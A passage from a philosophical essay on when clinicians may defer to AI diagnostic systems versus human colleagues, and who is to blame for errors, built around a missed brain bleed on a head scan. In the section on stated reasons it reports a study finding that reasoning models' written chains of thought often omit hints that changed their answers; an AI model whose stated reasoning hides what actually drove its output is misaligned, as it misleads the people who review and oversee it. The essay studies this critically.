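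Lange thinks the usual objections to preemption are stronger for AI. A user may have information that the system lacks, but assume that such an accurate system must have accounted for it. People can sometimes tell from an expert's hesitation that something is wrong, while many systems' outputs give no indication of uncertainty. And a doctor who defers to an unexplained output gives up her own reasons and gets none in return. The last objection applies equally to a ten-second phone call, except that the physician could have asked the neuroradiologist for his reasons.

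Lange's alternative is a version of the total evidence view. People should defer by default to a system with a well-established advantage, but withhold or reconsider their deference in any of four conditions:

- The question lies outside the domain in which the system has passed validation.
- There is evidence that the system is systematically biased or keeps making errors.
- A comparably reliable authority, human or artificial, disagrees.
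- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

In the headache case, the physician should hold back from relying on the AI system if the patient has metal clips in his head and nobody has tested it on such scans, or if she has heard that it keeps missing small bleeds. She should also hold back if the neuroradiologist disagrees with it, or if the patient collapsed when the headache began and the system received only the image. Much the same reasons would apply to relying on the neuroradiologist's opinion.

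But the thin white line doesn't meet any of Lange's four conditions. The system has processed the same image, so the line isn't new evidence, and a physician who is right 80% of the time isn't a comparably reliable authority. Lange says that the user defers if none of the conditions holds. The physician's own reading then has no more effect on what she believes than it would under preemption, although only by using it could she learn that this verdict is 69% likely to be right, not 97%. A fifth condition would fix this by requiring her to look for more evidence before relying on either reading when hers differs from the adviser's and a mistake would be serious.

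Lange expects few current AI systems to warrant even this conditional deference, though narrow medical imaging systems that have passed rigorous clinical validation come close.

### The rule of disagreement

Kempt and Nagel (2021), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, propose something close to that fifth condition. Under their rule of disagreement, if an autonomous AI system's diagnosis contradicts the physician's initial one, she must get an opinion from another physician. If the system agrees with her, she needn't do anything more. The rule assumes she has already made her own diagnosis.

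Their argument is about exchanging reasons, not error rates. Two doctors who disagree can exchange reasons until one persuades the other or they realise that they need more evidence. A machine won't respond to a physician's reasons as reasons. She can't confirm its diagnosis or properly explain why she rejects it, yet she has to justify whatever she decides. If she brings in another physician, she can discuss the case with someone who can also bear responsibility.

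Kempt and Nagel compare this to a doctor who asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion. The colleague disagrees, then dies in an accident before they can discuss it. They say that we wouldn't allow the doctor to adopt the dead colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer bear responsibility for it. But the diagnosis seems to keep its value as evidence, since the accident doesn't change how likely it is to be right. The story is more convincing as a reason to consult somebody else, but that reason applies to every adviser who can't discuss a disagreement, including a neuroradiologist who gives his verdict by phone and then can't be reached because he is on a long flight.

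Jongsma and Sand (2022), in *Agree to disagree*, reply that agreement needs justifying too. Two readers can reach the same verdict for different reasons or by coincidence, so a physician who can't find out how the system reached its verdict doesn't know whether it confirms hers. They argue that if she needs another physician when her verdict differs from the system's, she also needs one when the verdicts match. Every case would then require another physician and the system would save no time, which they consider a possible reason to reject the rule.

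The worked example partly supports the rule. Suppose the third reader also looked at the 740 scans on which the physician and the adviser agree. The third reader would contradict them on 90, but the first two would be right about 72 of those. A majority vote would never change an agreed verdict, but it changes 90 of the 260 disputed ones. Still, if the third reader thinks there is a bleed and the first two don't, there is a one-in-five chance of a bleed, which is well worth investigating.

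Agreement is also less reassuring if the physician and the system make the same mistakes. Pozzi and colleagues use the term "false confirmation" for cases where a clinician and an AI system agree and are both wrong, which makes the clinician more confident in the mistake. To estimate how often this happens, the hospital could send a random sample of agreed verdicts to an independent reader, rather than having another doctor read every scan. In the example, about 3% of agreed verdicts would be wrong if the errors were independent, and 7% if the physician and the system were both wrong about 60 scans.

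Pozzi and colleagues reject any fixed rule, whether to defer to the system, overrule it or call in another doctor. In their hypothetical case, a 75-year-old patient has a small blood clot in the lung and a history of bleeding from the gut. The system recommends a full course of blood thinners. The doctor prefers close monitoring, partly because the patient seems stable and is worried about the drugs. After seeing the recommendation, she might settle on a short course, which neither follows the system's advice nor overrules it. Calling in another doctor might cause a dangerous delay or simply add a third recommendation.

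They also complain that official guidelines tell clinicians to keep the power to overrule AI but don't say when to use it. Their example of how overruling a computer can go wrong is a 2015 rollercoaster crash at Alton Towers, a British theme park. The crash, which seriously injured five people, happened because someone overrode the ride's computerised safety system.

This argument is persuasive for treatment decisions, where doctors can compromise and the right choice depends on what the patient cares about. It is less persuasive for deciding whether a scan shows blood, because the answer is either yes or no. A hospital that sets no default for such cases also leaves each physician to guess what her colleagues will blame her for.

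### Following, overriding and failing to ask

These views are mostly about what to believe or how to organise a clinic, but each also implies when a physician would be at fault, as the table shows.

| View | Following the adviser | Overriding the adviser | Not seeking a third opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preemption | If she had reason to doubt that the adviser was an authority on this question | Unless she had such a reason or the mistake was clear | Not merely because her own reading differed |
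| Lange's four conditions | If she ignored one that applied | If none applied | If one applied and another reader could have settled the doubt |
| Rule of disagreement | If they disagreed and she asked no other physician | The same | After any disagreement, if another physician was available |
| Agreement needs justifying too | If she can't say why she accepted the verdict, even if it matched her own | If she can't say why she rejected it | Not in itself |
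| No standing rule | If she did it automatically | If she did it automatically | If there was time and it was likely to help |

Preemption has its harshest consequences for physicians who override the advice. Bjerring and Busch, whom Pozzi and colleagues discuss, think that a practitioner who meets her epistemic obligations will align her verdict with a superior AI system's. An experienced doctor's practical know-how may give her an excuse for not doing so, but not a justification, as those terms were used earlier. If she overrides the adviser on a hunch and turns out to be right, she was lucky, and her colleagues could still criticise how she decided.

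Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022), in *I'm afraid I can't let you do that, Doctor*, think that rejecting an AI system's diagnosis without adequate reasons is as problematic as rejecting a fellow physician's second opinion without them. But they also think the physician has the final say and a "prerogative to be wrong", so nobody should blame her merely because she disagreed with the system and made a mistake. They worry that doctors will protect themselves by letting the machine go first and then agreeing with it. A physician who does this loses the benefit of a second opinion, because she can no longer tell the verdicts that are 97% likely to be right from those that are 69% likely.

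Failing to ask is the most serious of the three faults in the headache case. Suppose the physician sees the thin white line, hears or reads "no bleed", says nothing about the line and sends the patient home. She would not be at fault under preemption, or under Lange's four conditions if none of them applied. But if this is one of the doubtful scans in the example, there is a 31% chance that the patient has a bleed. She also could not easily argue that asking would have made no difference, because if she was right about the line, the third reader would have agreed with her nine times out of ten. If there was nobody to ask at four in the morning, she could have kept the patient in hospital until someone was available, without first deciding whether she or the adviser was right.

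## Does it matter that a colleague can be asked for reasons?

A physician who sees a thin white line on a head scan and hears "no bleed" from the neuroradiologist can ask him what the line is. She can't ask an image classifier that gives the same answer. A critic could say this makes the comparison unfair, because we accept a colleague's unexplained opinion only because we could ask for the reasons.

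The critic is right that the cases differ, but it isn't obvious which physician the difference counts against. One chose to rely on a machine she couldn't question, while the other didn't ask the neuroradiologist for his reasons, though that was an easy chance to catch his mistake.

### When asking is worth the time

Being able to ask a colleague for reasons helps a physician catch errors only if she asks. If the neuroradiologist and the system are equally accurate, and she asks for no reasons in either version, her patients are equally safe. The chance of being questioned may make the neuroradiologist read scans more carefully, but his error rate already reflects that.

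The value of asking for reasons depends on how much doubt there is already. In the earlier example, the physician and her adviser disagreed about 260 doubtful scans, and the adviser was wrong about 80 of them. Suppose he can give convincing reasons for 95% of his correct verdicts and 60% of his incorrect ones. If she asks for his reasons each time, he fails to convince her on 32 of the 80 scans he got wrong and on only 9 of the 180 he got right. She would be sensible to have someone else read the scan whenever he fails to convince her.

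Suppose she questions every "no bleed", even when she has no doubts. At the Stockholm specialists' rate, 10 of 4,650 such verdicts would be wrong. She would catch 4 of those 10 and raise 232 false alarms.

She can therefore accept most verdicts without asking for reasons, but she is at fault if she doesn't ask when she has reason to doubt one. In routine cases, a machine's greater accuracy can also make up for its inability to answer questions. Questioning the neuroradiologist every time would reduce his undetected errors from 10 to 6, so a system that was wrong once in 775 verdicts would be just as safe. In a disputed case, she needs evidence about the particular scan, which a low average error rate doesn't provide.

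But she can get such evidence without asking the machine for reasons. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, distinguishes outputs that people can verify independently from those they can't. A parent whose daughter says she has cleaned her room can go and look, but if the daughter says school was great, the parent can only ask what made it great. "No bleed" is like the claim about the room, because the physician can verify it by finding another reader, repeating the scan or considering a lumbar puncture. With an opaque system, she loses only the quickest check, which is asking for reasons. If she sees the white line and does nothing, she is at fault in both versions, though perhaps a little more so with the neuroradiologist, because one short question might have been enough.

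Doctors may not exchange reasons as often as this comparison suggests. Exchanging reasons is central to the rule of disagreement that Kempt and Nagel propose, but a commentary on their paper is titled *Are physicians requesting a second opinion really engaging in a reason-giving dialectic?* The physician's ten-second phone call is not that kind of exchange, and many of the consultations Peterson describes, in which busy teams want to save time or share responsibility, aren't either. Kempt and Nagel can reply that their rule covers disagreements, and that doctors who disagree ought to discuss why, even if they often don't. That seems right, but a hospital can't claim the benefits of discussion when colleagues have no time to talk.

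### Equal standards or higher ones for machines?

Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object to demanding more openness from machines than from people. They argue that human decisions are opaque too, because people often rely on hunches and first impressions. A judge who has already settled on a fair outcome may search for a precedent to support it. When people explain a decision, they mention a few beliefs and aims, and nobody expects them to describe what happened in their brains.

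Zerilli and colleagues want machines to provide similar explanations, such as which factors counted most or what would have changed the result. A driver might learn from an insurer's system that he would have qualified for the cheapest rate if he had driven at night no more than 10% of the time. They think the amount of transparency required should depend on what is at stake, whether a person or a machine makes the decision. But they accept that if AI becomes much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, stricter rules for it would probably be justified, to get the most benefit from it.

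Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, give two arguments for holding algorithms to a higher standard. The first uses the crash of a Boeing 737 Max that killed 189 people. An automatic stability system relied heavily on one sensor, the sensor failed, and the system pushed the aircraft's nose down. To prevent another crash, engineers need to know about the system's design, and an explanation that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing wouldn't tell them about it. People can inspect and change an algorithm's design far more easily than a brain's, so they are also more responsible for it.

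Their second argument is that some networks have nothing like beliefs or aims that could explain their outputs. A driver understands how night driving relates to accidents, but an image classifier's output may depend on an arithmetical combination of pixel values that matches nothing people have a word for.

The first argument seems to apply more to developers and hospitals than to the physician, who has no use for a network's design at four in the morning. The second does apply to her. The neuroradiologist can tell her that the line is calcium and was there on last year's scan, but a list of influential pixels gives her nothing to compare with what she knows about the patient.

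Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, accepts that machines may be as transparent as people but argues that their opacity is more dangerous. The hidden processes in human minds are fairly stable and similar from person to person, while those in AI systems vary widely and change quickly. Hill's most dramatic example is the fear that an AI might turn the universe into paper clips, which no hidden human process would lead anyone to do. The patch that makes classifiers see a toaster is a smaller example. This difference is a good reason to test machines more thoroughly than people, but a weaker reason to demand explanations from them, unless the explanations would reveal such strange failures in time.

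In *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) consider the argument that doctors should worry no more about an opaque AI system than about the opacity of their colleagues' recommendations. They think the argument succeeds against a complete ban on opaque systems, but that doctors can still have good reasons to prefer a system they can understand, sometimes even if it is less accurate. This seems a fair conclusion to the debate about standards. It means the physician is not at fault merely for using an opaque system, though her hospital might be at fault for buying one if an equally accurate system could show her what it had found.

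### Reasons as commitments

Zerilli and colleagues emphasise that the reasons people give may not be what led to their decisions. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, replies that people tend to act in line with the reasons they have given. A recruiter who says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience has committed herself to considering experience. If she ignores it in the next decision, her colleagues will criticise her for inconsistency. So even if experience didn't determine the first decision, it is likely to influence later ones.

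The explanations that engineers add to an opaque system don't have this effect. Peters imagines a system that uses ethnicity to predict whether released prisoners will reoffend. A second model, built to explain the system's outputs, bases its explanation on age instead. Because age and ethnicity are correlated in the records, the explanation predicts the outputs fairly well, but the system keeps using ethnicity until a programmer notices.

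Peters's argument gives a hospital some reason to prefer staff who explain themselves, but it helps the physician's patient less. If the neuroradiologist says that a line is calcium because it was there last year, he may feel obliged to check old scans in future, but that doesn't correct the reading he has just given.

People can also commit themselves to reasons they have made up. In experiments on "choice blindness" that Peters describes, participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces. The experimenter secretly swapped the photographs and asked them to explain their choice. Most didn't notice, and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. When they later chose between the same faces, they tended to pick the one they had mistakenly defended. In a similar study of political opinions, the effect lasted at least a week, especially among people who had given reasons.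 A neuroradiologist who invents a bad reason might therefore repeat his error more consistently, though his colleagues might then find it easier to spot.

### How accurate are stated reasons?

The best-known evidence that people misreport their reasons comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977). The researchers asked shoppers to choose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. About 40% chose the pair on the far right and 12% the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all the shoppers denied its influence when the researchers suggested it. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their judgements by working out a plausible cause, much as an onlooker would.

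Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues suggest that we demand explanations from algorithms but not from judges or doctors because we wrongly believe we understand how people decide (described in Young, 2022). The physician may feel that she knows how a neuroradiologist reads a scan when she only knows what she would look for herself.

Experts' reasons may still be worth something. The shoppers had no good reason to prefer any of the stockings, so any reason they gave had to be wrong. A neuroradiologist usually does have evidence in front of him, even if he can't say exactly which part of it led to his opinion.

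The explanations that engineers add to image classifiers also can't be checked for accuracy, because nobody can read the network's original "reasoning". Robbins compares this to being told that a German sentence means "have a nice day" when you don't know German and so can't judge the translation. Robbins thinks such explanations can still suggest ideas for researchers to test, such as an unexpected sign of skin cancer.

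Many language models now produce an account of their reasoning, called a "chain of thought", as a series of written steps before the final answer. Unlike the explanations Peters criticises, these steps can influence the answer, because the model generates it partly from them. But they don't commit the model to anything in the next conversation, and they may leave out what mattered most to the answer.

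*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen et al., 2025) measured how often models' written reasoning acknowledges something that influenced their answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time. These models date from early 2025, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

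The models did better than Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers, none of whom mentioned position, but the comparison isn't fair to the shoppers. The models' hint was written into the question, while position probably influenced the shoppers without their noticing. In a hospital, a hint might be a request form that says "probably migraine". A language model drafting the scan report, or a tired radiologist, might lean towards "no bleed" because of those words and then cite only features of the image.

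Whether the physician can check a reason matters more to her than whether it caused the verdict. If the neuroradiologist says the line was there last year, she can open last year's scan. If it shows the same line, that is good evidence of calcium, even if he decided on instinct and remembered the scan afterwards. The same holds if a language model mentions the old scan. If she can't check a reason, she can only rely on the fact that the adviser produced one, which is good evidence only if the adviser would have struggled to find such a convincing reason for a wrong verdict.

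### Do explanations help people catch errors?

In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this by asking 623 laypeople whether photographs showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. Each person judged 12 photographs with and without help from an AI system that was right about 10 and wrong about 2. Some saw only the AI's prediction and a confidence score. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or a written explanation from GPT-4V, a language model. The table shows how the AI's help changed their accuracy, in percentage points.

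| What people saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Written explanations produced the largest overall gain, but they didn't help people tell good predictions from bad ones. They made people follow the AI more often, which helped because the AI was right five times out of six. If the effects stayed the same at other levels of accuracy, written explanations would be worse than a bare prediction once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

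In one case, the system wrongly classified an unusual but harmless mole as melanoma. GPT-4V, which had to explain that prediction, pointed out that one half of the mole didn't match the other. The explanation sounded sensible because asymmetry is a real warning sign. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that non-experts found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic.

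Xu and colleagues gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of typing in their own diagnoses for photographs of skin conditions. The physicians' first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time without AI, and the AI's help raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Physicians who saw only the prediction gained 25.8 points and those who also saw a written explanation gained 17.7, a difference that could be due to chance. Wrong predictions hardly affected the physicians' accuracy, whichever kind of explanation they saw.

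Xu and colleagues attribute this resilience to expertise, and report that 320 medical students deferred to the AI more on the same task. Expertise may be the reason, but physicians who would get only about one case in nine right on their own have little accuracy to lose. The result doesn't show that a physician who can usually recognise a bleed would reject a mistaken "no bleed".

Written explanations did help the physicians in one respect, by making their confidence a better guide to whether they were right. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. But among physicians who saw written explanations, the share who were right only when the AI was right was 19 percentage points higher if they saw the AI's suggestion before making their own diagnosis. The physician in the original headache case also gets the verdict before she looks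 at the scan.

Other studies give less reason for confidence in doctors' resistance. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations didn't prevent this. It also describes a study by Umerenkov and colleagues in which a language model's explanations made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although some contained errors. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports on 46 physicians who made 736 decisions about skin conditions with and without a language model. The physicians weren't told that some of the model's answers and citations were wrong.

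### Questioning a machine

Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2025), in *Critical Engagement*, make a case for explanations that doesn't rest on these averages. They argue that a system helps doctors more if they can examine its reasons, compare them with their own and decide whether to change their minds. In one of their examples, a doctor favours one treatment and the system recommends another, partly because of the patient's ethnicity. She looks into this and learns that people of that ethnicity are more likely to be genetically prone to a certain disease, which she had overlooked. She changes her mind and will know about this link next time.

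A doctor who disagrees with an opaque system has to either overrule it, though it is probably more accurate than she is, or abandon her own judgement without learning what was wrong with it. Kempt and Nagel, quoted by Lim and colleagues, write that such a disagreement is "not resolved but merely decided in favour of one side". Explanations can also help when the clinician and the system agree. For example, a nurse who suspects a cardiac arrest but can't say why might learn from the system's explanation which breathing pattern to watch for.

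Lim and colleagues don't claim that hospitals should always choose the more transparent system, since an opaque one may be more accurate. They also require an explanation to closely match how the system reached its output. Many explanations don't, and even one that does may be useless. They discuss a system that recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy partly because the patient likes badminton. They hope that better design and training will deal with such cases.

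For a head scan, a useful design might list every suspicious spot the system detected and how it classified each one. The list would show the physician whether the system had detected the thin white line, whereas a heat map has nothing to mark when the verdict is "no bleed". If the line was missing from the list, she would have a specific reason to distrust the verdict. If it was listed as calcium, she could look for an older scan.

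A fluent paragraph can be less useful than such a list. Lim and colleagues compare a language model that justifies another system's decisions to a skilled rhetorician whom a doctor hires to defend everything she does. Patients would have little reason to believe the rhetorician, who could defend the doctor's mistakes just as well. In the earlier example, the adviser was right in 69% of disagreements. If the neuroradiologist gives convincing reasons, the figure rises to about 78%, because he can't always find them for a wrong verdict. If a language model can give equally convincing reasons for right and wrong verdicts, the figure stays at 69%. A physician who responds to both advisers the same way will trust the machine too much.

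Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, worry about this response. Phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence" in a chain of thought make the system seem like a mind that has thought the matter through. Lack and colleagues think this makes deferring to the machine seem natural, and that people defer when they also believe AI is cleverer than people. Seeming to think wouldn't be enough by itself, since we know plenty of thinking beings whom we wouldn't ask to calculate a drug dose. Users often see only a summary of the steps, or a label such as "analysing".

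Lack and colleagues accept that chains of thought can make answers more accurate, but they would discourage people from asking a model for reasons for its outputs. Their argument is conceptual, and this advice seems too strong for a physician who can check the explanation. If the explanation mentions that the white line was there last year, she knows what to check. If she sends the patient home without checking, the explanation has not made the verdict any safer, and we should judge her as if the screen had shown only the verdict.

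## Does a professional carry more blame when the adviser cannot carry any?

Suppose an inquiry finds that the neuroradiologist said "no bleed" while watching football. His colleagues will blame him, and some will feel that this excuses the physician. If an AI system missed the same bleed, nobody could sensibly blame the system, so it is tempting to blame the physician who acted on its output.

### The argument from the unblameable adviser

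The tempting argument runs as follows:

1. If bad advice leads to a patient's harm, somebody is to blame.
2. A human adviser can be to blame, but a machine cannot.
3. So if the adviser is a machine, the person who followed it is to blame.

The first step of the argument is false. A neuroradiologist can read a scan carefully and still miss a bleed that most of his colleagues would have missed. In that case there may be nobody to blame. The conclusion also leaves out everyone else involved with the machine, such as the people who tested it. Both problems go away if the claim is only that the physician carries more blame when she has no colleague to share it with.

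We can test this by changing the colleague and keeping the physician the same. In one case, he read the scan carefully but still missed the bleed. In another, he missed it because a small stroke that morning had left him with a blind spot he hadn't noticed. In a third, he was careless, but he died of a heart attack an hour after the call, so nobody can hold him to account. The physician knew the same things and took the same care in all three cases, so the epistemic condition for blame gives the same result each time. If she had to take on any blame he couldn't carry, his heart attack would have made her more to blame for a decision she had already made.

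Doctors know beforehand that the analyser that measures a patient's potassium can't answer for its mistakes. Yet hardly anyone thinks worse of a doctor for acting on a false potassium result than for acting on a colleague's mistaken word. This counts against the argument that a professional is more to blame for relying on AI because she knew beforehand that it couldn't answer for its mistakes, whereas she expected that her colleague could.

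The argument treats blame as a fixed amount that someone has to take. Kiener's *AI and Responsibility* quotes the philosopher Michael Zimmerman's warning that responsibility "is not to be cut up, like a pie". If two assassins shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet would have killed him, each is fully responsible for his death, though neither is solely responsible. Similarly, whether a physician was careless doesn't depend on whether the neuroradiologist was careless too, or on whether there is anyone else to blame.

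The headache case is slightly different, because neither the missed bleed nor the discharge would have harmed the patient alone. It is more like a shooting in which the victim would have survived either bullet but not both. Kiener draws on the philosopher Sara Bernstein, who points out that how much each assassin contributes in such cases depends on the theory of causation. Each does less than in the first shooting if causing something means transferring energy to it, but more if it means making a difference, because the victim would have lived without that assassin's bullet. Whichever theory is right, the physician's contribution is the same whether a person or a machine missed the bleed.

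In one respect, a professional can be more to blame when relying on a colleague than when relying on an AI system. Boult (2024), in *Epistemic Complicity*, describes people who are to blame partly through someone else's failing. For example, a neighbour may fairly hold a father accountable if his ten-year-old son leaves the dustbin lid unsecured and raccoons make a mess of the neighbour's yard. Boult argues that people can also be complicit in another person's carelessness about evidence if they helped cause it. A physician who always demanded an answer within ten seconds might have taught the neuroradiologist to skip the finer images. An AI system has no duty of care to neglect, so she can't be complicit in its carelessness, though she can still misuse it.

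### Handing over part of the work

Although blame doesn't pass to the physician after the event, she can hand work to a colleague beforehand. Until she phones the neuroradiologist, she is responsible for getting the scan read. Once he accepts her question, he has a duty to examine the images properly and tell her if he can't judge them. She still has to give him the history and decide whether the patient can go home.

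Boyd (2022), in *Testimonial Epistemic Rights in Online Spaces*, discusses Sanford Goldberg's view that someone who relies on a rational being's testimony is relying on that being to have met its responsibilities in forming the belief. An instrument has no such responsibilities, so nobody can expect it to have met them.

Boyd also distinguishes two complaints that a misled person can make. If a friend tells you the wrong winner of a baseball game, you can blame the friend for poor work that you relied on. If an artist fills a park with holograms of cherry blossom and you think they are real, you can blame the artist for creating the illusion, but you made the mistaken inference yourself. A physician could make the first complaint against a radiology department that tested an AI system badly, and the second against a salesman who left a demonstration version running on a hospital computer.

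The duty to read the scan passes to the neuroradiologist when he agrees to read it, which is why the physician is no more to blame if the neuroradiologist later dies. A machine can't agree to take on a duty, so sending it a scan leaves the duty with the physician unless people have arranged for its output to replace a neuroradiologist's reading and have accepted the duties that come with that arrangement.

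A developer can vouch for how well a system performs in a stated use, and a regulator can allow its sale for that use. Neither can excuse a physician from a check that her hospital requires. The hospital can, because it divides the work among its staff. The table compares three arrangements.

| Duty | Neuroradiologist accepts the question | Hospital authorises the system for ruling out bleeds | Hospital installs the system without saying what it is for |
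|---|---|---|---|
| Make sure the source is accurate enough | Radiology department | Radiology department | Nobody has taken this on |
| Get this scan read | Neuroradiologist | Hospital, which has decided that the system's output will do | Physician, who must find a reader |
| Catch scans that the source can't judge | Neuroradiologist | Staff whom the hospital has named | Physician |
| Decide whether the patient can go home | Physician | Physician | Physician |

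In the last arrangement, the physician has to take more care than she does with the neuroradiologist. But she would also have to take more care if he glanced at the screen in passing and said, "Looks fine, but don't put my name on it." He is someone others can blame, but he has refused to take over the reading, so she still has to find someone who will. She has to take extra care because nobody has accepted that work, and a hospital can remove the need for it by dividing the work properly.

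If the hospital authorises the system but assigns nobody to catch unreadable scans, the hospital is at fault for that omission. The physician is also at fault only if she could have seen that something was wrong with this particular scan.

### Outsourcing

Gubka, Mindt and Schneider (2025), in *Mind Design, AI Epistemology, and Outsourcing*, seem to ask more of the person who relies on AI. They argue that researchers who hand over epistemic work to AI enhancements, such as neural implants, are no less responsible for mistakes in the work they report. The group that designed, marketed and sold the enhancement may sometimes share the responsibility.

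This doesn't support the idea that the physician carries extra blame, because her responsibility can stay the same without increasing. Her work also differs from a researcher's. Researchers present their findings as their own, and readers expect them to stand behind the whole paper, whereas the physician's own work is the decision to discharge the patient. If she writes in the notes that the neuroradiologist or the system found no bleed, she has shown where the reading came from. If she writes "I have reviewed the scan and it is clear" after seeing only the output, she has presented the reading as her own and can't fairly object if others treat it as hers.

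People also outsource thinking to each other. Ahlstrom-Vij (2016), in *Is There a Problem with Cognitive Outsourcing?*, defines cognitive outsourcing as handing over the work of collecting and processing information to other people. The physician does this whenever she phones the neuroradiologist, and she remains fully responsible for the discharge. If the argument from outsourcing is sound, it applies to the neuroradiologist as well as the AI.

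### Who owes the patient an answer?

Someone can owe the patient's family an explanation without being to blame for what happened. Much of the original argument's appeal comes from the family's reasonable demand for that explanation, which a machine can't give as a person could.

Mishra finds that writers on AI use "accountability" in three senses: working out who is responsible for a bad outcome, behaving as one should in the first place, and providing redress to the people harmed. To work out who is responsible, we first ask whether the act was really the person's own, then ask for a justification, and only then compare the act and the justification with a standard of conduct. So the physician has to give her justification before anyone can tell whether she deserves blame.

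Kiener goes further, arguing that people can owe an answer even if everyone already knows they did nothing wrong. On this view, someone is answerable for a harm if they caused or contributed to it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind. The main example is Bernard Williams's lorry driver, who runs over a child through sheer bad luck. If the driver shrugged this off as nothing to do with him, he would show disrespect to the parents. Kiener thinks they can demand an account from him, though he may need to say only that he did his best and that the failure was beyond his control.

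The argument for this builds on the legal philosopher John Gardner's claim that a reason doesn't disappear when someone fails to act on it. A parent who had reason to take the children to the beach today, and didn't, has reason to take them tomorrow or at least to apologise. The driver had reason to avoid hitting anyone. He can no longer do that, and the next best thing includes answering to the victim's parents. Kiener offers this as the best explanation of such cases but admits that it isn't conclusive. David Shoemaker, for instance, denies that the driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgement of his.

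The dispute hardly affects the physician, because the discharge did reflect her judgement. She owes the family an answer in both versions, and saying "the computer said it was clear" and walking away would be as poor an answer as doing the same with "the neuroradiologist said it was clear". *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026) similarly holds that clinicians can't delegate to AI their fiduciary responsibility to patients, which is roughly a duty to act in their interests. If a system suggests the wrong antibiotic and a patient suffers, the team responsible must acknowledge the failure, investigate it and try to repair the damage.

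Kiener argues that the difficulty with AI is that too many people are answerable. In one example, Carol writes software that speeds up a driverless car when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a brief gap in fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, has fitted fuel-efficient tyres with less grip. The car speeds up in fog and skids, which neither the software nor the tyres would have caused alone. Both Carol and Dan are answerable, and in practice so are many testers, designers and regulators. Nobody can hold all of them to account, but picking a few would be arbitrary and unjust.

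The physician is an obvious person to hold responsible because she is the one the family met. Kiener suggests it would be better for someone to take responsibility by declaring that they will answer. Others can then hold that person to account without singling anyone out unfairly. The head of radiology could do this when the hospital installs the system, and the physician would then answer only for her own part.

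Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, still see a gap, because they worry that doctors who lose control over a system may be unable to justify their decisions to patients or meet their professional standards, whether or not anyone is culpable. This is compatible with much of what Kiener says, because someone can owe an answer and have only a poor one to give. The neuroradiologist could tell the family that he saw the white line and took it for calcium. The head of radiology could tell them that the system misses about one bleed in ten and why the hospital accepted that rate. That is a real answer, but it doesn't explain what went wrong with this scan.

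### Compensation without blame

The patient may also need money for care, and the physician may look like the only source. But patients can be compensated without anyone being found at fault, as Mishra notes of New Zealand and Sweden, which use no-fault systems instead of medical negligence law. Under such a system, the patient's need for money gives nobody a reason to exaggerate the physician's mistakes.

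Liability rules can also affect how carefully doctors work. *Explainability matters* (2025) considers an opaque system, which it calls an "Oracle", whose manufacturer may bear some or all of the liability for its errors. A doctor who sees the output before deciding can then protect herself by following it, even if the system isn't very accurate. Shifting liability to the manufacturer may be fair, but it doesn't make following a bad system reasonable.

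Mishra notes that better standards could mean that fewer patients are harmed but more are harmed without anyone being responsible. Suppose a hospital's neuroradiologists miss 100 bleeds over several years, 30 of them through carelessness, while an AI system would miss 80 of the same bleeds with nobody at fault. The system would spare 20 patients, but the number of missed bleeds with nobody to blame would rise from 70 to 80. Mishra thinks it would be "backwards" to put closing this gap in responsibility ahead of better results for patients. This seems right, because a hospital that kept the neuroradiologists just to have someone to blame would miss 20 more bleeds.

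### The fairness objection

Even if the argument from the unblameable adviser is wrong, hospitals and inquiries may act as if it were right. *Clinicians Risk Becoming "Liability Sinks" for Artificial Intelligence* warns that clinicians may become little more than a "sense check" on a system and still be legally responsible for decisions made with it. They would carry this responsibility without understanding or controlling how the system reaches its recommendations. Sparrow and Flenady raise a similar worry about the testimony gap. If we want to rely on machines and nobody will vouch for them, we may unjustly hold people responsible for claims they couldn't vouch for.

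In *Clinician in the loop*, Toro-Tobon (2026) argues that putting a doctor in charge of checking AI shifts responsibility for its safety from developers to doctors. In the opening example, an endocrinologist examines a patient's thyroid with ultrasound and judges a lump to be a harmless cyst, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Following the tool could lead to unnecessary and possibly harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she has to document and justify not doing a biopsy, and the patient may be harmed if the tool was right.

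One reply is that a doctor who accepts the benefits of a system should accept responsibility for its mistakes. This is fair if she chose the system and could easily have asked a radiologist instead, but much less fair if the hospital told her to use it and no radiologist was on duty.

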